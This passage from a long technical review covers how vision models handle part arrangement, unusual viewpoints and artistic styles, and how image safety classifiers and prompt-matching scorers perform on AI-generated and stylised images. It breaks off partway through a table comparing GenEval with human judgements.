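Restricting patches to their near neighbours sharply reduced DINOv2's score, especially in the middle layers. Restricting them to distant patches made little or no difference. The supervised ViT-B/16, which had a low CSS, changed less when its patches were restricted to near neighbours. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the early layers process local detail, the middle layers reinterpret it using distant parts of the image, and the last layers collect the results. Further tests on four sizes of DINOv2 also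 pointed to the middle layers.

However, the two restrictions remove very different amounts of the image. Away from the edges, a patch has 13 of the 256 patches within two steps, counting itself, so the first restriction cuts off about 95% of the image and the second about 5%. Some of the damage could come from how much information is missing rather than how far away it is. Letting each patch attend to 13 distant patches would be a fairer comparison. The supervised ViT-B/16 is a partial control, because it lost a similar share of its connections and its class token changed less.

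A second analysis, which also works for convolutional networks, compared the vectors a network produces for different pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, two pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar vectors. After the midpoint, the vectors for two pictures of the same animal became more similar, and by the last layers sharing pieces no longer affected similarity. In ResNet-50, pictures with shared pieces had the most similar vectors throughout.

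In networks with a higher CSS, the animal tended to influence the last layer more (a correlation of 0.80) and the pieces less (−0.70). These correlations are partly expected, since a network that represents both pictures in a pair almost identically can hardly name two different animals.

### When does a network learn to use arrangement?

The way a transformer encodes position seems to matter. Attention has no built-in information about where patches lie, so designers have to add it. The standard ViT learns a separate vector for each absolute position, such as "third row, fifth column". Relative encodings instead tell attention how far apart two patches are. A rotary encoding does this by rotating the vectors *q* and *k* that attention compares. Along one axis of the image, for patches at positions *m* and *n*,

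(*R*_m *q*) · (*R*_n *k*) = *q* · (*R*_(n−m) *k*),

where *R*_m is a rotation by an angle proportional to *m*. The result depends on the distance *n* − *m* and is the same wherever the two patches are in the picture. Doshi and colleagues tested several versions of ViT-B/16, all trained on class labels.

| Position encoding | CSS (%) | Pairs right, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (standard) | 23.6 | 17 |
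| Relative | 38.9 | 28 |
| Rotary, mixed version | 48.6 | 35 |
| Rotary | 51.4 | 37 |
| Rotary, mixed version, plus absolute | 52.8 | 38 |

The rotary versions scored too similarly to rank, but each got at least twice as many pairs right as the standard network. This suggests that a network can learn a good deal about arrangement from class labels alone. But Doshi and colleagues don't say whether the networks were otherwise trained identically, so better training may explain part of the gain.

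They attribute the highest scores to training goals that link small views of an image to large ones. In DINOv2's training, a student network sees a small crop and must match the output of a teacher network that sees a larger one. A fragment of a wolf is easier to match to the whole wolf if the student has learned how such fragments fit together. Training on captions could have a similar effect, since captions describe the whole picture. Training a network to fill in missing pixels does not appear to be enough. This explanation comes from comparing existing networks, which also differ in size and training images. No experiment in the paper changes only the training goal.

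In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) had more control over what their networks learned, because they trained them to identify patterns composed of letters using either the configuration or local cues. Their hypothesis came partly from research on faces, which found that people's use of configuration held up better across viewpoints than their use of separate parts.

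The networks trained on configuration performed better when the patterns were rotated, resized or contained new features. When both kinds of cue were available, configuration had the stronger influence. Jang and colleagues found that sensitivity to configuration emerged in the later layers, without feedback connections, and that the results extended to images of faces.

Networks without special part detectors can therefore learn the arrangement of parts if it helps with the task. It helps only a little in classifying ImageNet photographs, as BagNet's good accuracy showed. The letter experiments also somewhat support the idea that learning arrangement helps networks recognise objects across styles, because an artist drawing a horse makes a similar change, replacing the features but keeping their layout. But clean letter patterns lack the clutter of a photograph and the distortions of a caricature.

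### Shapes made of houses and trees

An arrangement can be recognisable even if its parts have nothing to do with the object. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used this to test vision-language models, including multimodal chat models. In their image collection, IllusionBench, the elements of a scene form a hidden letter, face or animal. To make each image, they gave an image generator a black-and-white mask of the shape and a description of the scene. For a medieval village, for example, the generator arranged houses and paths to trace the shape.

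People found nearly all the shapes. According to Hemmat's summary of the study, the best models in a group that included GPT-4 and Gemini scored below 40% without examples. This task is more extreme than recognising a drawing, because a drawn horse's leg still resembles a leg, while a house gives no clue to the animal it helps to form. The model therefore has to ignore what the parts are. A model that answers "village" has also correctly recognised something in the picture.

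*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the development of human vision reduced this reliance on the scene. On 6,874 IllusionBench images, with 16 shapes in 11 scenes, networks trained this way named the scene about 20% of the time, compared with about 60% for other models. In a smaller comparison, only these networks grouped the images by shape. CLIP, an ordinary ResNet-50 and ResNet-50s trained on stylised images grouped them mainly by scene, which fits the finding that stylised training adds little sensitivity to configuration.

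Models also struggle with shapes that have no name. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could match two images of the same abstract shape after a change of orientation, texture, colour or surroundings. GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen models did significantly worse than people, as did DINO and CLIP networks. The models relied mostly on the meaning of a shape, which helps little when the shape is abstract. In *GlyphPattern* (Wu, Kim and Anderson, 2024), GPT-4o scored only 55% on 954 questions about visual patterns in 40 writing systems.

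DINOv2 may therefore do well on anagrams without a general ability to recognise how parts are arranged. The anagrams show nine familiar animals, and a network could learn the layout of each without being able to compare unfamiliar shapes. All these language-model results date from 2024 and 2025, so models from late 2026 may do considerably better.

### Does the score predict robustness to style?

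Doshi and colleagues found that CSS predicted performance on each of four other tests better than shape bias did. The table shows the correlations across the 86 networks.

| Test | CSS | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy photographs | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Relying on the object more than the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Following phase (roughly, where the edges lie) when two images swap it | 0.73 | 0.52 |
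| Range of detail sizes needed for recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

None of the four tests uses artwork, so they provide no direct evidence about style. The 86 networks range from AlexNet to very large transformers trained on web data, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using configuration from the effect of being a better classifier overall.

A more specific objection to using CSS as evidence about style is that the anagrams are themselves renditions. The descriptions given to the image generator specified a painting of the animal in simple black paint on a grey background. A network trained on many paintings may score higher because it recognises painted animals more easily. SigLIP was trained on captioned web images, which include artworks, while the supervised ViT-B/16 with the low score was trained on ImageNet, which has very few.

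Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the black paint could be unfamiliar to some networks. They reply that even networks with a low CSS can classify single anagram pictures, so the main problem must be configuration. But this reply is hard to assess because they give no accuracy figures for single pictures in the main text or the appendix. The next table uses three invented networks to show why those figures matter. For the last two, success on one picture in a pair is assumed to be independent of success on the other.

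| Invented network | Single pictures right | Both right (CSS) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores arrangement, always names one of the two animals | 50% | 0% |
| Uses arrangement, but recognises few paintings | 41% | 17% |
| Uses arrangement and recognises most paintings | 88% | 77% |

The second network has about the same CSS as ResNet-50, although its only weakness is with paintings. It also classifies many single pictures correctly, but that doesn't show that it fails at configuration. The larger set of 1,440 pairs doesn't resolve the objection, because it tests whether the scores are stable, not whether painted images give some networks an advantage.

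The results for position encodings are evidence against familiarity being the whole explanation. If the rotary networks also trained only on ImageNet, they can't have scored around 50% because they saw more paintings. A direct test would measure CSS for the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained with and without renditions, or use anagrams that look like photographs.

Even if CSS measures configuration well, networks can get better at recognising artwork with little improvement in CSS. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, ResNet-50s with stylised or mild adversarial training beat the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Neither kind of training raised CSS much, so the gains probably came from relying less on texture and colour. Doshi and colleagues did not compare CSS with accuracy on either collection, so it remains untested whether a network that uses configuration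 better would gain more on drawings than these did.

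## What happens when the viewpoint is unfamiliar?

An unfamiliar viewpoint changes which parts of an object are visible but mostly preserves its colours and textures, which is almost the opposite of what a drawing does. A drawing of a bus from the side omits the paint and reflections but keeps the windows above the wheels. In a photograph taken from the front, the paint is still visible, but a windscreen and two headlights replace the side windows.

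The layout of the parts changes in the image, though not on the bus itself. Suppose a bus is 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, with axles 6 metres apart, and the camera is far enough away to ignore perspective. If the camera moves round by an angle ψ from the side view, then

apparent width = 12 cos ψ + 2.5 sin ψ and apparent distance between axles = 6 cos ψ.

At 60 degrees the bus looks 8.2 metres wide and its axles look 3 metres apart. At 90 degrees it looks 2.5 metres wide, and the axles line up one behind the other. A model that learns where parts lie in a flat image has to learn a new layout for each view, as the deformable part model did for bicycles. The alternative is to represent the object in three dimensions, where the distances between parts stay the same.

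From some viewpoints, no method can recognise an object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examines nine large pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2. It separates accidental views, such as a painting seen from an angle that hides the picture, from views that are merely uncommon, such as a high-back cushion seen from an unusual angle. A fair test should contain mostly uncommon views rather than accidental ones.

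### ObjectNet

People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, built a test set that avoids these habits. They paid 5,982 people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned each person a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), an object rotation (one of 50) and a phone position (above the object, at 45 degrees or to the side). It showed the rotation as an animated box with labelled faces, because a picture of a real chair might have influenced which chair people picked. Most people could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

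The researchers checked 95,824 photographs by hand and kept 50,000 in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. They banned training on the images and gave each one a one-pixel red border so that others could spot copies in their training data.

Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes. The newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap did not close. Training the last layer of a ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet images raised its accuracy there from 29% to 39% with eight images per class, and to only 50% with 64.

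### How much of the drop comes from viewpoint?

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to background, rotation and camera position, which they controlled. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst cases by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera position.

These gaps are probably overestimated, because the researchers ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each class before averaging. Each class has about 160 images, or about 40 per background. With so few images, the best and worst of four equally difficult backgrounds would differ by well over ten points by chance alone, and the best and worst of three equally difficult camera positions by about ten. Each of the 50 rotations has about three images per class. The overall drop is real, but this breakdown is weak evidence about its causes.

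Another objection, raised by Borji (2020) in *ObjectNet Dataset*, is that ObjectNet's photographs often show several objects, while ImageNet's usually show one, so a network may be marked wrong for naming another object in the photograph. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet images from the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, then tested six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than in his own tests on whole images. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

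However, his scores for whole images were lower than the published ones, so only 10 to 15 points of the original drop disappeared. He estimated that even if cropping added 30 points to the published scores, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. The gap could be larger, because his estimate compares cropped ObjectNet images with uncropped ImageNet ones, and cropping might have raised ImageNet scores too.

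Borji also found wrong labels, classes that people easily confuse (such as bath towels and dishcloths) and objects that are extremely hard to recognise, but he did not count them. Barbu and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 95%, based on seven people who named the objects in each scene. Borji points out that this is a different task from naming one isolated object.

More recent ObjectNet scores are hard to compare with those from 2019 because results depend on whether the test uses 113 or all 313 of the dataset's classes. In Xing and colleagues' tests, the original CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 26.5 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this small model from 2021 is a poor guide to how the best systems of 2026 perform.

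### Familiar objects in strange poses

Researchers can use computer graphics to change an object's pose (its position and orientation relative to the camera) without changing anything else. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, correctly named 83.2% of images of these objects in typical poses. In random poses, its median accuracy was 3.09%.

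The random poses behind the second figure varied in distance as well as rotation, although the figure is often taken as a measure of sensitivity to rotation. Many of the poses made the object small in the picture, and the correct answers were concentrated among those where the object was closer. In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues separated the effects by taking poses that the network had classified correctly and changing one aspect at a time to a random new value. The figures below are medians across the objects.

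| What changed | New poses misclassified | Smallest change that caused a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% change in size |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

Rotation alone changes most of the network's answers, though distance matters as much. The network recognised ball-like objects in far more poses than other objects, as one would expect if changes in outline and visible parts cause the mistakes.

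Nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also misled AlexNet and ResNet-50. When Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate fell from 99.7% to 6.7% on those objects, but only from 99.8% to 89.2% on seven new objects from the same classes. The network seems to have memorised how each training object looks from many sides without learning how other objects in its class look from those sides. Thirty objects are very few, though, and the researchers accept that training on many more might help.

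*Objaverse* (2022) uses a much larger collection of 3D objects, each shown in 12 random orientations. It compares how often a model is right on a single view with how often it is right on at least one of the 12, and reports a dramatic difference. But some difference is inevitable, even if unusual views are no harder to recognise. A model with a 30% chance of being right on any view would get at least one of 12 independent views right 98.6% of the time.

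### ViewFool and ImageNet-V

Random poses include many that no photographer would choose. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, limited the camera to positions from which people should still recognise the object, and looked within those limits for the views most likely to mislead a network. They represented each object as a neural radiance field, a network that learns from about 100 pictures what the object looks like from any direction. If *R*(*v*) is the picture from viewpoint *v*, the method looks for a range of viewpoints *p* that achieves

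max_p { E[ ℓ(*f*(*R*(*v*)), *y*) ] + λ *H*(*p*) }, with *v* drawn from *p*.

The first term is the network's average error ℓ, as in a pixel-level attack, except that the attacker can only move the camera. The second term, the entropy *H*, rewards a wide range of views, so that the result doesn't depend on placing a real camera exactly. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified for 100 synthetic objects.

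| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural views | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Random views within the limits | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Views from the misleading range | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| View at the centre of that range | 98 | 92 |
| Same view, drawn from the original 3D model | 91 | 88 |

About half of the accuracy that ResNet-50 loses between natural views and the misleading range is already lost on random views, which involve no search. The last row shows that flaws in the radiance fields explain only a small part of the mistakes. Dong and colleagues also filmed eight real objects from viewpoints close to those their method had found. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of them, including a toy-sized school bus, which it classified as a harmonica. It made no mistakes on the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

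The researchers turned the views that misled ResNet-50 into a test set, ImageNet-V, with 100 pictures of each of the 100 objects on a white background. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70% to 80% on natural views of the objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a very large vision transformer.

Like ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V is harder for networks that resemble the one used to select its images, so its scores are close to worst-case. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) handles this problem better by showing each object both upright and rotated, without a background, and reporting separate results for the rotated images that were classified correctly by the network used to select them.

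### Separating viewpoint from texture and weather

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (*OOD-CV*, 2021) tried to isolate each kind of change in real photographs. They covered ten classes of rigid object, such as cars and motorbikes, and searched the web for unusual examples with terms such as "car+hotdog". They discarded images that were unusual in more than one way, which left 2,632. For pose and shape, they also split an existing collection so that the training and test images did not overlap in the property being tested.

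The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the ten classes. The researchers cropped every image to the object, so the kind of clutter Borji described affects the results less.

| Training | Usual images | Pose | Shape | Texture | Context | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.2 |
| Stylised images | 86.4 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 73.6 |
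| AugMix | 87.6 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 75.2 |
| Adversarial | 83.7 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 72.6 |

An unfamiliar pose lowered the standard network's accuracy by 11.4 points. AugMix added 5.9 points on unfamiliar textures and 6.0 on unfamiliar weather, but nothing on pose or shape. Zhao and colleagues say that methods such as AugMix slightly reduce accuracy on pose and shape. Most of these reductions are smaller than the roughly two-point variation they report in the standard network's shape score, so it is safer to say that the methods don't help. This is probably because they change how a surface looks but not the object's geometry.

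Changing pose and context together lowered accuracy by 24.5 points, more than the 17.9-point sum of the losses from changing each separately. This may be why ObjectNet, which varies rotation, camera position and background at once, is so difficult.

OOD-CV does not separate the kinds of change perfectly. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), researchers trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training images and tested it on artificially generated pictures with increasingly severe weather. The network stayed more accurate on these than on OOD-CV's weather photographs, which suggests that the photographs differ from the training images in more than weather, although the generated pictures may simply be easier to classify.

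### Neural mesh models

If the parts of an object keep their arrangement only in three dimensions, a model could store them in 3D. *NeMo* (2021) does this with a mesh, a coarse 3D surface made of connected points, that roughly represents a whole class of objects, such as cars. Each point stores a list of numbers describing what a network should find at that place on the object.

Given a photograph, the program proceeds as follows:

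1. An ordinary network turns the photograph into a map of features.
2. The program places the mesh in a candidate pose and works out where each visible point would appear in the image.
3. It compares the features stored at those points with the features found there.
4. It adjusts the pose to improve the match and repeats the comparison.

In simplified form, the chosen pose is

*m*\* = argmax_m Σ *F*(π_m(*k*)) · θ_k, summed over the points *k* visible in pose *m*,

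where θ_k is the list stored at point *k*, π_m(*k*) is where that point appears in the image, and *F* gives the features found there. The stored features can stay the same when the camera moves, because π_m accounts for the change in layout.

On OOD-CV, Zhao and colleagues compared NeMo with a ResNet-50 that estimates pose by choosing among a fixed set of orientations. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 30 degrees of the true orientation. On objects of unfamiliar shape, NeMo was correct 51.7% of the time and the ResNet-50 43.5%. NeMo also did better on unfamiliar poses, but in unfamiliar weather the two were about level, at 49.8% and 49.5%. Training NeMo with AugMix raised its accuracy in unfamiliar weather to 56.7% and kept its advantage on shape and pose, so NeMo and AugMix seem to fix different weaknesses.

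This is the best support so far for the claim that explicit structure makes a model more robust, but the task was finding an object's orientation, not naming the object. A 3D model has an obvious advantage at a task about 3D geometry. The ResNet-50 classifier in the earlier table was not compared with NeMo.

Later models apply the idea to classification. *NOVUM* (2023) matches an image's features to a "neural object volume" for each class. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) gives each class a simple box-shaped mesh and picks the class whose volume aligns best with the image. It also replaces the thousands of stored feature lists with a small set of recurring ones, so a person can see which regions led to the answer. *NOVUM* shows a dozen partly hidden, damaged or unusual photographs that it classified correctly but at least one competing model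 did not. Examples selected this way show what the method can do, but not how much more accurate it is.

### What a 3D model costs

An ordinary classifier needs only the name of the object in each training image. To record an object's pose for OOD-CV, an annotator chose the most similar 3D model from a library and marked several matching points on the photograph. With the other labels and checks, this took about 15 minutes per image, or more than 650 hours in all. At that rate, labelling 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 12,500 hours. *DINeMo* (2025) aims to avoid this work by training neural mesh models without 3D annotations.

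OOD-CV also has only ten classes, all of them rigid objects. Zhao and colleagues left out bottles and televisions because they couldn't find enough unusual examples. A single mesh suits a car better than a cat, which can curl up or stretch. NeMo's search for a pose is also slower than an ordinary classifier, because it repeats the comparison many times for each image, while a classifier runs once.

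### Training on many views

The alternative is to keep an ordinary network and train it on more views. Ruan, Dong and colleagues trained classifiers on the views they were most likely to misclassify, and reported significantly better robustness to viewpoint in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023). The same project produced ImageNet-V+, a larger test with 100,000 misleading views of 1,000 synthetic objects, described in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023).

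*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) does something similar for vision-language models. It starts from OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned web images, and adjusts less than 5% of the weights. The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent before and after tuning.

| Model | ImageNet-V+ before | ImageNet-V+ after | ImageNet before | ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 |
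| ViT-B/16 | 44.2 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 53.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 77.3 |

After training on two billion web images, these models were still unreliable at recognising objects from unusual angles, but a little extra training improved them greatly. The smallest model then did better on the misleading views than the largest had before the extra training. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose slightly.

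These gains are much more encouraging than Alcorn and colleagues' failure with new objects, and they required no 3D model during use. But ImageNet-V+ consists of synthetic objects. If the tuning images included similar ones, some of the improvement could come from adapting to computer graphics, and the gain on real photographs taken from odd angles could be smaller.

### Does robustness to viewpoint go with robustness to style?

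None of these studies reports how accuracy on unfamiliar views correlates with accuracy on artwork across a range of models. Dong and colleagues come closest, suggesting that ImageNet-V scores may be unrelated to other robustness scores because AugMix, DeepAugment and adversarial training did not do well on it. AugMix and DeepAugment did help on ImageNet-R. Similarly, on OOD-CV, AugMix improved accuracy on unfamiliar textures but not on unfamiliar poses. However, OOD-CV's texture test uses photographs of real objects, such as a car painted like a hot dog, so it is only a rough substitute for artwork.

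Adversarial fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy by more than twice as many points on ObjectNet, which tests unfamiliar viewpoints, as on ImageNet-R, which tests artistic styles. ObjectNet's unusual backgrounds may explain part of the difference.

Across very different models, accuracy on unfamiliar viewpoints and accuracy on artwork would probably still rise together, because a better classifier tends to improve on most tests. Larger models of the same family did better on ImageNet-V, and CLIP models trained on web data are far ahead of older networks on artwork. Measuring effective robustness on both kinds of test could remove that shared improvement. Judging by the training methods compared so far, little correlation would remain.

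## What does this mean for systems that check images made by AI?

People can ask an image generator for a horse as a photograph, a woodcut or a comic panel, seen from any side. Programs that check the results therefore routinely have to handle artwork and unusual viewpoints. A program trained mainly on photographs faces distribution shift when people request illustrations.

Three kinds of program check images made by AI. Safety classifiers check whether an image breaks a rule, such as a ban on graphic violence. Automatic scorers check whether it matches the prompt, the text that the user typed. AI-image detectors check whether a generator made it. There is evidence that all three can be less accurate on unfamiliar images, but few tests show how much of the loss comes from style.

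### Safety classifiers on real and generated images

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight safety classifiers on real and AI-generated images. The real images came from LAION-5B, a public web collection, and the generated ones from Lexica, a gallery of pictures users made mostly with the generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers' 158 search terms covered 11 categories of unsafe content from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. Three of the researchers labelled 12,932 images by hand and discarded those they couldn't judge, which left about 10,100. They agreed only moderately (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes are probably matters of opinion.

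The study's measure is the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of violating images that a classifier flags) with precision (the share of flagged images that really violate the rule):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. The table shows F1 for two of the categories. A dash means the classifier doesn't cover the category.

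| Classifier | Learned about safety from | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violent, real | Violent, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Real images | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | Real images | 0.78 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Q16 | Real images | – | – | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Not stated | 0.83 | 0.73 | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
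| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The three classifiers trained only on real images did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, did better on them. The most useful comparison is between NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded, because both add a simple classifier to CLIP's features. On sexual images, NSFW_Detector's performance fell by about as much as MultiHeaded's rose. The examples used to train the final classifier therefore seem to matter, even when the features come from a model trained on plenty of artwork.

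The general-purpose models, all multimodal chat models, show no common pattern. LLaVA did much better on generated images in both categories. GPT-4V did slightly worse on them in both, but about equally well across all 11 categories.

The different shares of unsafe images distort these differences, because F1 rises with that share. About 44% of the generated images are unsafe, against 36% of the real ones. If a classifier flagged 80% of unsafe images and 20% of safe ones in both groups, its F1 would be 0.74 on the real images and 0.78 on the generated ones. The test may also have been unfair to Stable Diffusion's filter. If some of the Lexica pictures had already passed through that filter, the unsafe ones among them were ones it had already missed.

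The comparison also isn't between photographs and art, since a web collection such as LAION-5B includes drawings, and generated pictures can look like photographs. Qu and colleagues therefore grouped the misclassified images by similarity and looked at a typical image from each group. Several groups of generated images that classifiers had wrongly passed showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, and others consisted of small pictures arranged in a grid.

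They also tested style directly. They took 40 realistic images that classifiers trained on real images had flagged correctly, and used Stable Diffusion to repaint each one as an oil painting at six strengths. Removing cases in which the content had changed left 17 originals. In general, the stronger the style, the fewer versions the classifiers flagged.

This is the most direct evidence in the study that style causes misses, but it is weak because the classifiers had identified every original correctly, so any alteration could only lower the score. Altering the same images by the same amount while keeping them photographic would show how much of the loss comes from the painted style.

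### Missed content or a different rule?

If a safety classifier passes a drawing of a bloody battle, it may have failed to recognise the wounds, or it may have learned from labels that mark drawn battles as acceptable. Training on more drawings could help it recognise the wounds, but people have to decide whether a drawn battle breaks the rule.

Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in artistic form. In their test, they judged images by content and intention, regardless of form. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, instead counted all artistic nudity as safe. They tested three nudity classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed, 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table shows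 the percentage of images each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Removed artworks | WikiArt nudes | Pornographic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 95.8 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 7.4 | 72.2 |

Under these labels, every flagged artwork is a false alarm. Private Detector flagged the fewest, but it also failed to flag more than a quarter of the pornographic images. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general, not better at telling art from pornography. The three classifiers gave conflicting results for 37% of the WikiArt nudes.

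A program that could not recognise painted bodies at all would get a perfect score on the WikiArt nudes, because they are all labelled "safe". NudeNet flagged the removed artworks more than four times as often as the WikiArt nudes. About two thirds of the removed works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, so NudeNet may recognise bodies less often in paintings. But the removed works may also be more explicit, and the "safe" labels do not help to decide between these explanations.

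A better test would give each picture two labels, one for what it shows and one for whether that breaks the rule. Testers could then change one thing at a time, such as the depiction, as in the oil-painting experiment. They could also test the same picture under different rules, because newer safety classifiers let users change the rule.

### Classifiers that read the rule

Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built *LlavaGuard*, a classifier that receives a written policy along with the image and returns a verdict, a category and a reason. To teach it to follow the policy, they added copies of unsafe examples to the training data, changing the policy to permit the image's category and the correct answer to "safe". The same picture of cannabis can then be a violation under one country's rules and acceptable under another's.

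The larger LlavaGuard model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe images) of 90.8% on Helff and colleagues' own test set, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o. The comparison favours LlavaGuard because it was trained on images labelled under the same policy as the test set. Its training images came from an existing research collection and from web searches, and the researchers recommend adding AI-generated images to both training and testing.

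People also reviewed LlavaGuard's verdicts on images from five collections, two of them AI-generated, and agreed with 88% of the verdicts. This figure pools all five collections, so agreement on stylised pictures could be considerably lower.

Google's model of the same kind, described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), was trained more deliberately on style. A program combined a topic, a setting, a region and an image style, such as pixel art or pointillism, into a prompt, and Google's generator Imagen made a training image from it. This produced about 10,000 images for each of three policies (sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content), and the researchers added 120,000 real images from the web.

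On Google's internal test, ShieldGemma 2 flagged 89.7% of the sexually explicit images with a precision of 87.6%, for an F1 of 88.6%. On images from UnsafeBench, its F1 for the same policy was 64.2%. The internal test images were generated in a similar way to the training images, so a drop on images from other sources is unsurprising. A smaller share of violating images in UnsafeBench could also have lowered the F1. Google reports no results by style, although its program chose a style for each picture.

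The Google researchers had first relabelled the UnsafeBench images under their own policies, which greatly reduced the number of violations. Many of the original labels therefore reflected a different rule. The researchers also ran LlavaGuard on these images twice, once with its original policy and once with Google's. The table shows the percentage of permitted images that each model let through.

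| Google's policy | LlavaGuard, original policy | LlavaGuard, Google's policy | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 27.3 | 68.6 | 88.7 |
| Violence | 13.0 | 40.1 | 95.9 |

LlavaGuard checked the same pictures both times, so its ability to recognise their content hadn't changed. Many of its apparent mistakes came from applying a different rule, although the layout of the instructions changed along with the policy. The remaining gap between LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 could be due to poorer recognition or to what LlavaGuard learned from its original labels.

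A written policy could permit drawn violence and forbid photographs of it. LlavaGuard's training exceptions permit whole categories of content, so they don't show whether it would follow a rule that depends on how the content is depicted. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduces SafeEditBench, a test of how well such classifiers handle different policies. The researchers wanted to edit safe images into harmful ones as well as the reverse, but their editing tool refused to create explicit harmful content. Most of the edits therefore change an image's context or move it closer to the borderline. These edits test how a classifier applies a rule more than whether it recognises different styles.

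### Scoring a picture against its prompt

Developers of image generators also need to know whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, automated this with an object detector that had learned from COCO's labelled photographs. For "a photo of a red apple and a green bowl", the process would be:

1. The detector looks for an apple and a bowl and outlines them.
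2. The program cuts out each object and replaces its background with grey.
3. CLIP chooses the most likely colour for each object.
4. The picture passes only if both objects are present in the right colours.

Other prompts test the number of objects or their relative positions. GenEval's judgments matched those of human annotators on 83% of 1,200 images, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of annotators. But every prompt began with "a photo of", so this result is little evidence of how well GenEval works on other styles. Ghosh and colleagues report that the detector fails on some kinds of images, including clip art and simple artistic renderings.

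*Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses object detection in a related scoring method. The detector worked on three example images but failed on the fourth, a non-photorealistic one, and this failure spoiled the score. Depth estimation still worked well on that image.

GenEval has also become less accurate on newer generators. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight generators. For six of these generators, the table compares the percentage of pictures that GenEval accepted with the percentage that people accepted.

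| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
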